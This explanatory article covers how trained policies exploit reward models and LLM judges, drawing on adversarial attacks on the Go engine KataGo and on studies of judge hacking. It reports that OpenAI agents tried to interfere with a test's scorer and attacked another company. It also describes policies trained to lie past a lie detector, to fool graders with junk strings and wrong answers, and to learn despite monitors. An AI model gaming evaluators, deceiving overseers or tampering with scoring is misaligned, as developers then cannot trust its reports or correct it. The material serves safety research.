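# Exploitable superhuman evaluators: how trained policies game strong reward models and judges

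## Evaluators, policies and what it means to exploit a judge

Many AI systems learn from scores that another AI system produces. The *evaluator* is the trained model that scores answers or game positions, and the *policy* is the system being trained, which writes the answers or chooses the moves. Evaluators make mistakes, so training a policy to get high scores can teach it to produce work that the evaluator overrates instead of good work. An evaluator is exploitable to the extent that this can happen.

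Go programs far stronger than any human lose to opponents that amateurs can beat, so an evaluator with an excellent average record can evidently still make very large mistakes. Improving evaluators may therefore not be enough to stop policies from exploiting them. This matters because human grading is slow and expensive, and the obvious substitute is a strong AI grader. It is less clear how far the Go result applies to the graders of language models.

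### Three kinds of evaluator and the training loop

Game engines contain a *value network*, which estimates the chance of winning from a given position. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network has a policy head, which gives a probability for each possible next move, and a value head, which serves as its value network. A search procedure uses both to look ahead before each move. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and its value head learned to predict who won those games. The training target was therefore the actual result under the rules, but only for games between versions of KataGo.

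A *reward model* gives a numerical score to a whole piece of text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual recipe. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers then fit a network whose scores r predict the picks:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If one answer scores two points higher than another, there is an 88% chance that people prefer it. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so a score of 7 is meaningful only in comparison with another score.

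An *LLM judge* is a language model with a grading prompt. It receives instructions, the question and the answer, and returns a verdict. Sometimes it also receives a reference answer or a rubric, which is a list of criteria for that question. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more and one piece of AI feedback costs less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he says that human preference data is noisy but not very biased, while AI-made preference data has little noise and a lot of bias. This matters for exploitation because a policy can learn to exploit a consistent bias but not random noise.

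Reward models and LLM judges sit in the same reinforcement-learning loop. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, the evaluator scores them, and an optimizer changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For a policy π with weights θ, the change is proportional to

Ψ · ∇ log π(answer | prompt)

The gradient term is the direction in which the answer becomes more probable, and Ψ is a single number for how good the answer was. In GRPO, a popular version of the algorithm, Ψ comes from comparing each answer's score with the average of a group of answers to the same prompt. (A value network has a comparable job inside a game engine. Search favours moves that lead to highly rated positions, and the policy head learns to imitate what the search chose.)

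The evaluator affects the policy only through Ψ. If a bad answer gets a high score, the update reinforces it just as it would a good one. Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of its starting model. This penalty keeps the policy closer to ordinary text but does not distinguish deserved scores from undeserved ones. In the simplest set-up, developers also use a *frozen evaluator*, whose weights stay fixed while the policy changes.

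### Misleading an evaluator and tampering with the grading

*Reward hacking* means earning a high score by exploiting the evaluator's errors instead of doing the task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it with two functions: the true objective, which nobody observes directly, and the proxy that training uses in its place. Hacking occurs when optimization shifts the policy towards outputs that score higher on the proxy but lower on the true objective.

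*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes how OpenAI built a reward model to give its AI a "Nerdy" persona. The reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so models trained against it learned to mention them. OpenAI used some of those models' outputs to fine-tune newer models, and several versions of ChatGPT kept bringing up goblins.

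In that story, the reward model and the code that read its scores worked as built and nobody altered them, but the scores were a poor guide to what OpenAI wanted. The survey's taxonomy separates exploits of this general kind, which act on the evaluator through the outputs it grades, from environment-level exploits, in which an agent with access to tools rewrites the tests, edits the logs or changes the reward itself. A rough test is to imagine the judge and all the grading code on a machine that the policy can never reach. Only exploits that mislead the evaluator would still work there, because tampering requires access to that machine.

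METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) documents a case of tampering. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 looked for ways to interfere with its automated scorer and attacked another company, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. Better isolation is a sensible response to tampering, but it doesn't stop a judge from giving high marks to bad answers, which is the problem discussed here.

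### Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy

A judge's low error rate protects less than it seems to, because the rate depends on the source of the answers as well as on the judge. Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that a judge wrongly accepts 1% of the wrong answers drawn at random from an ordinary model. Suppose also that the accepted answers share a feature that a policy can reproduce, such as a certain confident phrasing. A policy that writes only answers of that sort gets full marks every time and is wrong every time, so the same judge's error rate rises from 1% to 100%.

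The policy need not start anywhere near that point. If each round of training doubles the odds of an accepted answer against a rejected one, the accepted kind grows from 1% of the policy's output to 56% after seven rounds and 91% after ten. (The example leaves out correct answers, which also earn reward and compete with the exploit.)

A judge's average-case accuracy is its accuracy on answers from a fixed source, usually a test set. Its worst-case accuracy is its lowest accuracy on any policy's answers.

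Real judges show the same split. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model on maths problems, with reward coming only from an LLM judge that could see the reference answer. The six judges they measured had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on right and on wrong answers) of 0.93 to 0.99 on the policy's own answers. Yet one with an accuracy of 0.979 accepted a lone opening brace, "{", as a correct answer on 63% of problems. Such a flaw barely lowers the measured accuracy, because ordinary models almost never answer a maths problem with a brace.

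A policy may not find the flaw on its own. Without intervention, the policy produced junk strings of this general type in only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers, and control runs without planted strings showed no exploitation in 300 training steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the strings in the policy's earlier fine-tuning data so that it would sometimes produce them. For each type of string, they multiplied how often the policy writes it by how often the judge accepts it, and called the product *exposure*. A string that makes up 2% of the policy's answers and is accepted by the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of 1.2%, or about three undeserved rewards in each training step of 256 answers.

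The policy began exploiting the judge in 12 of the main runs, all on hard problems. In all 12, it took up the string with the highest exposure first. The string the judge accepted most readily came first in only six. Exploitation on hard problems makes sense because an accepted junk answer is often the only rewarded answer in its group, so the update reinforces it strongly.

A worst-case error therefore does harm only if the policy can come across it during training. That makes such errors less worrying in short runs with small models, but presumably more worrying in long runs, where rare strings get many more chances to appear. Accuracy alone was also a bad guide to which judge would fail. On hard problems, the policy exploited the judge with accuracy 0.979 in all three runs. The model that judge was fine-tuned from had a lower accuracy of 0.933, but it accepted the brace on only 13% of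 problems and was exploited in one run of three.

### Exploitability

Game theory has an exact notion of worst-case performance. Take a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other side's loss. The *value* of the game to a player, v\*, is what that player can expect if both sides play perfectly. A *best response* to a policy π is an opponent that does as well as anyone could against π in particular. The *exploitability* of π is what the best response earns above the game's value, which equals what π falls short by:

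exploitability(π) = v\* − (the expected result of π against its best response)

For example, in rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the value of the game is 0. A player who always chooses rock has exploitability 1, because an opponent who always chooses paper wins every round. A player who chooses rock 40% of the time and the other two 30% each has exploitability 0.1, because an opponent who always chooses paper wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%. A player who chooses each with equal probability has exploitability 0. If both players do this, they are at a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

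Go has about 10^170 positions, so nobody can compute a best response. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, train an approximate one instead. Once one player's policy is fixed, the game becomes a single-player learning problem, and ordinary reinforcement learning can search for a strong reply. An attacker trained this way to exploit one particular opponent's weaknesses is called an *adversarial policy*. Its score is a lower bound on what a best response would earn, so a failed attack is only weak evidence that the opponent is hard to exploit.

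Timbers and colleagues also point out that exploitability doesn't measure how hard a winning strategy is to find. A strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because both lose every game to a best response, even though the first is obviously the better player. A measured exploit is therefore informative only together with the amount of training and computation needed to find it.

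Training a language model against a frozen judge has much the same structure. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever the judge scores highest, which amounts to searching for a best response, even if nobody intends an attack. The analogy is imperfect, though. The rules of Go settle who won, but a judge's mistakes show up only against a *gold standard*, a trusted measure such as an answer key. Training against a judge also isn't zero-sum, because a policy can score well by giving good answers. The natural counterpart of exploitability for a judge is therefore the share of *wrong* answers that a policy can get it to accept.

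Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured something close to this. He trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school maths problems, against frozen judges that saw the problem and the solution but no answer key. His "fooled fraction" compares the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts during training with the share it accepted at the start:

fooled fraction = (share now − share at start) / (1 − share at start)

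A fooled fraction of zero means that the judge accepts the same share of wrong answers as before the policy was trained, and one means that it accepts all of them. A 7-billion-parameter judge went from accepting 16% of the smaller policy's wrong answers to accepting 47%, a fooled fraction of about 0.37. The policy's accuracy on fresh problems stayed at about a third.

The accepted answers can look reasonable. In one from the larger policy, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. Every step is right until the last line, which gives the total as 31 instead of 41, yet the same judge accepted the answer with a score of 0.82 out of 1. Like an adversarial policy in Go, such a training run gives a lower bound on how much the judge can be fooled, since a longer run or a different policy might fool it more.

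### What "superhuman" means for an evaluator

In Go, "superhuman" has a fairly clear meaning, which is that the engine beats the best human players. ELF OpenGo, an earlier program, won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30, and KataGo beat ELF OpenGo. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo, given enough search, is far stronger than any human. These claims describe the average results of the whole engine, network and search together, against opponents who are trying to play good Go. They don't rule out the value network severely misjudging positions that such opponents never produce.

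No match against a champion can show that a reward model or LLM judge is superhuman. One could call a judge superhuman if it agreed with a gold standard more often than the best human graders do, but that too would be an average over some set of answers. Most of the judges in published exploitation experiments fall far short of this and are strong only relative to the policy. Wang's judges have between 0.39 and 16 times as many parameters as the policy they grade. He recorded how well two of them solve the grade-school problems themselves, and they get about 60% right, roughly the same as his larger policy. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports experiments in which policies of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters were trained with judges of 3 and 20 billion, and a stronger grader of 120 billion was used only for evaluation. The judges of Lyu and colleagues have a different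 kind of advantage, since they can see the reference answer.

Fooling a judge of this kind shows that being bigger or better informed than the policy is not enough to prevent exploitation. It leaves open whether a policy could also exploit a judge that grades better than any person. The most direct evidence on evaluators clearly above human level comes from Go.

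## How a weak player makes a superhuman Go engine misjudge the board

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player captures a group by occupying its last liberty, and the captured stones come off the board. A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Whoever controls more of the board wins.

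### How KataGo picks a move

KataGo combines its policy head and value head through a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. The search builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time, and each position it adds counts as one *visit*. To decide where to look next, the search walks down the tree. At KataGo's own turns it follows the move c with the highest

V(c) + α · P(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

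V(c) is the average value estimate over the positions examined so far after move c, and P(c) is the policy head's probability for that move. n(c) is the number of positions examined after c, N is the total number examined from this point in the tree, and α is a constant. The second term steers the search towards moves that the policy head favours and that the search has hardly tried yet. At the opponent's turns the search reverses the signs, since the opponent is assumed to choose the move that is worst for KataGo. When the search has used all its visits, KataGo usually plays the move that received the most.

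V(c) is the weak point because every value it averages comes from the value head, unless the line of play reaches the end of the game. Search can correct a bad estimate only by following the game far enough to reach positions that the value head evaluates correctly. If the value head also misjudges the later positions, the search averages estimates that share the same error.

In ordinary games this hardly matters. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network without search is about as strong as a weak professional, and that KataGo passes the best humans at around 128 visits per move. At 512 visits they put its rating at about 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the top human at the time. That gap implies that KataGo would win about 98% of their games.

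### Training the attacker

KataGo was bound to have weaknesses, but nobody knew how much compute it would take to find one. Wang and colleagues therefore tracked the attacker's training compute as well as its win rate, since anyone could beat KataGo by training a similar engine for longer.

The attacker could only place stones and pass, like any other player. Its only special access was the ability to run KataGo's network on any position, without seeing the network's weights. KataGo stayed fixed throughout. The attacker's network had the same general design as KataGo's but was much smaller and needed about a fiftieth of the computation per position.

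The attacker trained by playing against KataGo instead of itself, and it learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not to imitate it.

The attacker also needed a different search, because a normal search assumes that the opponent chooses moves the way the searcher does, and KataGo chooses very differently. Whenever the simulated game reached KataGo's turn, the attacker's search drew a move from KataGo's policy head. This lets it find lines of play that work against KataGo, including ones that a sensible opponent would refute at once. However, it treats KataGo as a player that never searches. A more accurate version runs KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's simulated turns, but this multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses.

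The attacker's network started from random weights because it had no access to KataGo's, and because a random start made it more likely to find odd strategies than to become another strong, conventional player. A random network loses nearly every game, so at first it had almost no wins to learn from. However, KataGo's training method includes side tasks, such as predicting which player will end up owning each point, that let a network learn even from lost games. KataGo's developers also publish its whole training history, so the attacker could follow a curriculum, starting against early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones whenever it won more than half its games. In the longer of the two main training runs, the later stages kept KataGo's strongest network and raised its search step by step to 131,072 visits per move, and the win rate required to move on rose to 75%.

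### Winning by getting KataGo to pass

In its first successful strategy, the attacker secures one corner, leaves almost everything else to KataGo, and scatters a few stones around KataGo's area. KataGo passes, the attacker passes too, and the game ends with the attacker ahead on points. Under the computer rules used in these games, an empty area counts for a player only if it borders no enemy stones. The attacker's corner therefore counts in full, but most of KataGo's much larger area doesn't count because it borders the attacker's stray stones. KataGo would have won if it had kept playing.

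This attacker won 99.9% of its games against the strongest KataGo network playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues examined 250 of the games closely. After KataGo's last move, its value head put its chance of winning above 99.5% in every game, but it won only three. On average, it predicted a win by about 135 points when it was one move away from losing by about 86. The attacker's value head, in a far smaller network, predicted that the attacker would win 98.6% of the time, and it won 98.8%. Neural networks can evidently judge these positions well if they have trained on them. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo misjudges them because they differ so much from its self-play games.

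Two humans would agree that the stray stones were as good as captured, take them off the board and give KataGo the win, so some people suspected that KataGo was just playing in a human way. Wang and colleagues answer that they had switched off its optional features for human-style play, and that it had trained on these rules more than any others. Their answer seems right, and KataGo did lose the game it was set up to play. But the exploit weakens quickly when KataGo searches. With only eight visits per move for KataGo, the attacker's win rate dropped to 15%. Giving the attacker an accurate model of KataGo's search brought this back up to 88%, but even then it won only 8% of games at 16 visits.

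A hand-written rule blocked the exploit. It forbids KataGo to pass while it has a legal move outside its *pass-alive territory*, which is roughly the area it would keep without defending it again. The attacker then lost all 1,000 of its test games. KataGo's strength hardly changed, as the patched version won 461 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one when both used 2,048 visits. The patch also created a small weakness. In some positions, whoever moves first in a certain area loses stones there, so the right choice is to pass, but the patched KataGo has to move. Another attacker, which started from an early KataGo network, learned to set up such positions.

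### Winning with a ring of stones

The team then repeated the training against the patched KataGo. This run used about a hundred times as much compute as the earlier one, just under 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and produced an attack that doesn't rely on passing. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large group in the shape of a ring and then captures the whole ring. This *cyclic attack* also works on the unpatched KataGo, so it doesn't depend on a side effect of the patch.

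| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins, patched KataGo | Attacker's wins, unpatched KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 of 1,048 games | 1,000 of 1,000 games |
| 4,096 | 95.7% of 1,052 games | 97.3% of 1,000 games |
| 1 million | not tested | 82% of 50 games |
| 10 million | not tested | 72% of 50 games |

The attacker used 600 visits per move in all of these games. The last row is the least certain, since 50 games leave a 95% confidence interval of roughly 58% to 83%. Even a 58% loss rate would be remarkable for an engine so far above human level. At 10 million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

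Much of the attacker's training compute went to running KataGo with so much search. The attacker needed about a million training games, less than 2% of the number KataGo had trained on. An earlier version of the attacker, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute, already won 94% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

After about 220 million training steps, the attacker consistently beat KataGo without search by capturing large groups that were short of liberties, but it still lost almost every game when KataGo used 4,096 visits. By about 270 million steps, it was mostly building rings. It didn't start to win reliably against KataGo with search until close to 500 million steps. Anyone who had stopped the run halfway would have concluded that moderate search made KataGo safe.

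Wang and colleagues describe a typical game in which the patched KataGo plays black with 1,600 visits per move. White, the attacker, opens so badly that KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning is above 90% before move 10, and a strong human in its place would be well ahead. At move 20 white starts a small square clump of stones in one quarter of the board. By normal standards the clump is dead, meaning that black can capture it at any time, whatever white plays. White's other stones stay mostly near the edges, and black takes over the centre.

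At move 74 white begins to use the dead clump. Over the next hundred moves or so, black's stones link up into a loop around the clump, while white slowly builds a wall around the loop. Black's ring now has white stones inside and outside it, and it is running short of liberties. Black could still save the ring and win by a huge margin with one simple move, which a person who had played for only a few months might find, but KataGo plays elsewhere. After white's move 189, nothing can save the ring. The game goes on for another 109 moves, but black has lost too many stones to recover.

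### KataGo's estimate before the capture

KataGo's win estimates show that its evaluation was wrong in these games, not just that its search missed the saving move. In the games that Wang and colleagues examined, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. In some games it swung wildly before settling on a loss. The attacker's estimates of the same games changed much more slowly and were less confident.

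Some of that early confidence was reasonable, because KataGo was far ahead and correct play would have kept it there for most of the game. The clearest errors come after the last chance to save the ring. The project's web page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes KataGo as still confident of victory many moves after it has irreversibly lost. Wang and colleagues counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to win and the capture in two samples of 25 games. The average was 6.4 moves when KataGo used little search and 8.4 moves when it used 10 million visits.

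A further test links the error to the ring itself. Wang and colleagues took positions containing a ring and changed a stone or two to break the ring. They chose changes that made almost no difference to the real situation, so the same groups were safe or doomed and the best next moves were the same. When several KataGo networks evaluated both versions without search, many gave the two boards drastically different evaluations. Inside the network, the difference was clearest in a few channels of one late layer. Newer KataGo networks, whose developers had added some ring positions to the training games, differed from the older ones in the same channels.

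David Wu, KataGo's creator, has suggested that the error comes from how the network counts liberties. To judge whether a group is safe, the network has to pass information about liberties from stone to stone. On a ring, this information can travel all the way round, and the network may not detect that it has returned to a point already counted. It would then count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe. This fits the evidence but remains a hypothesis. Rings are also rare in normal play, so self-play would have given the value head few chances to learn to judge them correctly.

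### Why beginners beat the attacker

Both attackers are poor Go players. Wang and colleagues put the cyclic attacker on a public Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of around 17 kyu, a novice's level. Tony Wang, a team member and Go novice, beat the cyclic attacker by 36.5 and 65.5 points and the passing attacker by more than 250 points in both games, according to *Human games*, the project's page of game records.

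The results form a circle in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker. Ratings such as Elo can't represent this circle because they give each player a single number. If the attacker were better at Go in general, it would beat amateurs too, so its wins must come from something particular to KataGo.

In the human games, the attacker's search still predicted KataGo's replies rather than a person's, which may have been unfair to the attacker. Wang and colleagues accept this as a flaw in the test but doubt that it changes the outcome, since the exploits transfer poorly even between versions of KataGo. For example, as the passing attacker specialized in beating the newest network, its win rate against an older, weaker one fell to around 22%.

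Many researchers would not have expected such a circle at this level. Idealized versions of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium that no opponent can exploit. Some had also argued that circles of this kind matter mainly among weak players and fade as skill increases in games like Go. KataGo's self-play was evidently too far from the ideal for either argument to apply.

The weakness is also simple enough for a person to exploit. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then beat KataGo at 100,000 visits per move without any computer assistance. (The attack works on some other Go engines too, and retraining KataGo on ring positions has helped only in part.)

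### What more search can and cannot do

With unlimited search, KataGo would never make a mistake, because it would follow every line to the end of the game and would not need the value head's guesses. To test how much search it takes to avoid particular traps, Wang and colleagues chose ten positions from games KataGo had lost, each at its last chance to win, and reran the search with more visits. At the original 1,600 visits, KataGo ranked a losing move first in all ten. It ranked a winning move first in two of them at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000 and eight at 500,000.

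Search helps quite a lot, but these positions came from an earlier version of the attacker that had trained only against KataGo with up to 256 visits. The final version had faced far more search, and the longer wait before the capture suggests that it set deeper traps. Wang and colleagues took five positions from its wins over KataGo with 1 million visits and gave KataGo 1 billion visits on each, but it still chose a losing move in all five. If an attacker can keep delaying the decisive moment, the defender is at a disadvantage, because the number of possible continuations grows very quickly with each extra move.

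The win rates in the table may even flatter search as a defence. The attacker was still using the shortcut that treats KataGo as a player without search, and this gets less accurate as KataGo searches more. In four of ten lost games that the team examined, the attacker could have captured the ring or was one correct move from doing so, yet it let KataGo escape. In some of these cases it wrongly predicted that KataGo would leave the ring undefended. Against KataGo with 1 million visits it lost 9 of 50 games, and in 5 of those it had reached a winning position first. When Wang and colleagues replayed these five positions with KataGo's search included in the attacker's model, the attacker found the winning move in every one, although one of them took 100,000 simulated visits. (There is a smaller bias in the other direction. To finish the games in reasonable time, the team spread KataGo's largest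 searches over up to 1,024 parallel threads, which makes each visit somewhat less useful.)

Timbers and colleagues had meanwhile attacked a replica of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose training method KataGo adapts. Their attacker also used the opponent's policy head to predict its moves, and they raised the opponent's search in stages from 1 to 800 simulations per move. They report a win rate of around 90%, which Wang and colleagues read as 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that the replica at 800 visits was somewhere between the level of the top 300 human players and slightly superhuman, so KataGo was the harder target. Timbers and colleagues don't explain how their attacker wins, so it's unclear whether it found the same weakness, but their results make it less likely that exploitability is just an oddity of KataGo.

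Timbers and colleagues also compared two AlphaZero agents that differed only in how they trained their value networks. One won about 77% of the games between them. Without the curriculum, the attacker won roughly 40% of its games against that stronger agent and only about 20% against the weaker one. Choosing an engine by head-to-head results would therefore have selected the one that was easier to exploit, though two agents are far too few to support a general rule.

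## The argument from beaten Go engines to gamed overseers

When KataGo misjudges a ring, the only harm is a lost game of Go. A similar blind spot in a reward model or LLM judge could matter more, because the policy being trained would learn from the mistake. Adam Gleave, who was on the team that beat KataGo, and colleagues at the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI generalized this worry in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) into an argument about *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend.

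They distinguish the *main model*, which will eventually act in the world, from the *helper models* that developers use to train or check it. A reward model is one kind of helper, and the policy it grades is the main model. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Most proposals for aligning a main model rely on helper models to train or check it.
2. Machine learning systems are exploitable, and helpers will probably stay exploitable as they become more capable.
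3. Where a helper supplies the reward, training favours whatever gets a high score from it, including outputs that exploit its errors.
4. The main model is therefore likely to learn to exploit the helper, and will then behave differently from what its developers wanted.

The Go result supports only the claim that helpers will stay exploitable. Safety researchers had often assumed that AI systems would become robust, meaning hard to exploit, as they became more capable. KataGo is a good counterexample because Go engines should be unusually hard to exploit. They are trained to withstand an opponent, and search gives them extra protection.

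Gleave and colleagues rely on the field's track record to argue that every helper is exploitable, since one counterexample can't show that. Researchers have known since 2013 that tiny changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it. Nearly a decade later, a leading defence could guarantee the right label for 77.8% of test images against very small changes, while the best undefended classifier correctly labelled 91.0% of unaltered images. When the permitted change was three times as large, but still invisible to people, the guarantee covered only 54.6%. The defence also lowered the classifier's accuracy on unaltered images to about that of undefended classifiers four years earlier.

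Gleave and colleagues knew of no machine learning system performing a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. This is fairly strong evidence, but many of the attacks on image classifiers use detailed information from inside the network, which a policy in training doesn't normally have.

### Which schemes are most at risk

Gleave and colleagues rated five kinds of alignment scheme on the main model's ability and incentive to exploit the helper. They call the ratings subjective.

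| Scheme | Ability to exploit | Incentive to exploit | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The main model's ability to exploit the helper depends on how much computation it can spend searching for an exploit and how much information it has about the helper. When the helper is a learned reward model, the main model gets many tries but has no access to the helper's weights, which presumably explains the "medium" rating for ability. The incentive is high because training maximizes the score the helper gives.

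Scalable oversight means using AI to help people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone, for example by having two AIs debate it. It gets the same ratings because the AI assistant still supplies the reward. It should make people harder to trick, but it doesn't protect against an answer that fools both them and the assistant.

In imitation learning, the model learns to copy human demonstrations. The nearest thing to reward hacking is copying the demonstrations too closely, which is fairly harmless. Gleave and colleagues see some remaining risk that a model could develop its own aims and hide them from other checks. The main drawback is that imitation only reaches roughly human performance.

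Iterated distillation and amplification is an attempt to get past that limit. Developers start with a model that imitates people, let it answer harder questions by asking copies of itself sub-questions, and train a new model to imitate the combined answers. The model has little incentive to exploit its copies, because it does better by avoiding questions that would make them fail. But it is well placed to find their weaknesses, because it shares them. A single bad answer could also spread through the rest of the process.

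Auditing tools check a model without supplying its reward, so the model can't refine an exploit by trial and error. Repeated audits can still select for models that the tool misses, because a company is unlikely to abandon an expensive model after one failed check and will probably adjust the training and try again. As a hypothetical example, if a tool catches 90% of bad models and a company keeps producing bad models until one passes, there is a 65% chance that one passes within ten attempts. If developers put the tool's verdict into the reward, they lose the protection altogether. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes models that consistently learned to reward hack despite a monitor that penalized them for it.

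### How long helpers might stay exploitable

Gleave and colleagues also estimated whether researchers would solve robustness before transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the whole economy) arrives. They set a low bar, counting robustness as solved once nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if smaller exploits remain. They gave a 20% chance that this happens before transformative AI, 45% that it happens afterwards and 35% that it never happens.

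The 20% reflects the chance of a sudden insight, or of steady progress as systems become more capable. The 45% is based on the money and automated research that transformative AI would bring, and on the history of cryptography. Codebreakers defeated one cipher after another for decades, but the current standard, adopted in 2001, has held up so far. The argument for "never" is that attackers improve too, and that human-level intelligence hasn't made people immune to manipulation.

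These estimates implied an 80% chance that developers would have to build the first transformative systems with exploitable helpers. They date from March 2023, shortly before GPT-4's release, and depend heavily on how soon transformative AI arrives. Gleave and colleagues thought robustness was unlikely to be solved within ten years because the previous ten had brought little progress. Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down. If that estimate is plausible, the chance of solving robustness first is probably well below 20%.

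### Where the Go analogy holds and where it breaks

Gaming a grader is in some ways easier than beating KataGo. The Go attacker has to win under the real rules, so it needs a position that KataGo misjudges and a way to turn that misjudgement into captured stones. If the ring survives, the attacker gains nothing from KataGo's mistaken confidence. A graded policy gets its reward as soon as the evaluator makes the mistake. For example, the answer that gave 31 pictures instead of 41 received its 0.82 once the judge had read it. KataGo can also search for a better reply at every turn, while a reward model only scores the finished answer.

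The Go attacker has much more freedom, however, and could play absurd moves from the beginning. A policy starts as a language model that writes sensible text, and many of the strings that would fool a judge are ones it almost never produces. The KL penalty can also hold it near that starting point, because training then maximizes

score − β · (KL divergence)

where a larger β keeps the policy closer.

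Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested how much this restraint matters. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question. In one example, a finance chief asks an AI assistant about rumours of a problem, and the assistant either admits the fault recorded in its internal log or denies it. As the helper, they used a lie detector based on a language model's internal activity.

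They simulated human labellers who prefer a lie to the truth unless the detector exposes it. A truthful answer scored 1 point, a lie that the detector missed scored 2, and a lie that it caught scored −1, so the highest-scoring behaviour was to lie without getting caught. They trained a reward model on the resulting preferences and then trained a policy against the reward model.

The policy lied in only 8% of its answers when the detector caught 95% of lies, but in 93% when the detector caught 57%. When the detector caught about 70%, the outcome depended on the strength of the penalty, β. A strong penalty reduced lying to near zero, but with β below 0.05, around 90% of answers were lies that the detector missed. With the weakest penalty, every answer followed one stilted template that began "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest".

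The KL penalty can thus keep a policy honest even when lying would earn more reward. Cundy and Gleave also tried a method that learns from a fixed set of answers, so the policy never experiments with its own. With that method, lying stayed below 25% with realistic detectors, which fits the low rating for imitation learning. The penalty works only if the starting model is honest, though, and Cundy and Gleave note that developers of reasoning models are using ever smaller values of β. This advantage over Go may therefore be shrinking.

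KataGo's network is also tiny compared with language models, and it learned only from self-play. A large grader trained on a huge variety of human text may have fewer blind spots as glaring as KataGo's misjudgment of ring-shaped groups.

A policy can exploit a judge without wanting to fool anyone. Gleave and colleagues point out that the "adversary" may just be gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a well-known case in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. It earned full reward without knowing what the reward was for, and a policy could learn to exploit a judge in the same way.

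Some models now seem to take their graders into account. The OpenAI agents that METR investigated tried hard to find out how their test was scored. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano has said AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for. This probably makes exploits easier to find, because a model that can predict what its judge rewards doesn't have to discover them by chance.

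### Is a hacked reward model dangerous or just wasteful?

Even if policies do exploit their evaluators, it isn't obvious that this is dangerous. Gleave and colleagues worry that a competent main model will learn the wrong behaviour from an incompetent helper. They don't expect the danger to come from the helper itself. Most of the errors look like incompetence, as when KataGo misses a threat that a beginner might see, and an AI with gaps like that seems unlikely to take over the world. Gleave and colleagues partly agree, and they took such errors as a sign that transformative AI was further away.

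Another objection is that the main model will learn the wrong behaviour, but that this will do little harm. A policy that writes gibberish for a high score is useless, so its developers will notice, collect new human judgements and train it again. On this view, an exploitable reward model just makes training less efficient, and companies have a strong commercial incentive to fix that. Whether human feedback can arrive quickly enough to keep up with the policy is a separate dispute. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) provides some recent support for the point about incentives. It covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

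This objection is convincing for exploits that people can recognize, but much weaker for work that people can't check, which is where developers most need strong AI graders. A subtly wrong answer that looks excellent may bring no complaints, so developers would have little commercial reason to fix it.

Undeserved rewards might also change the policy more broadly. Suppose a model starts out harmless and training accidentally rewards it for misleading its evaluator. When the developers discover the exploit and penalize it, the model might stop misleading them or get better at not being caught. Sceptics doubt that occasional rewards for strange outputs would affect how a model behaves elsewhere.

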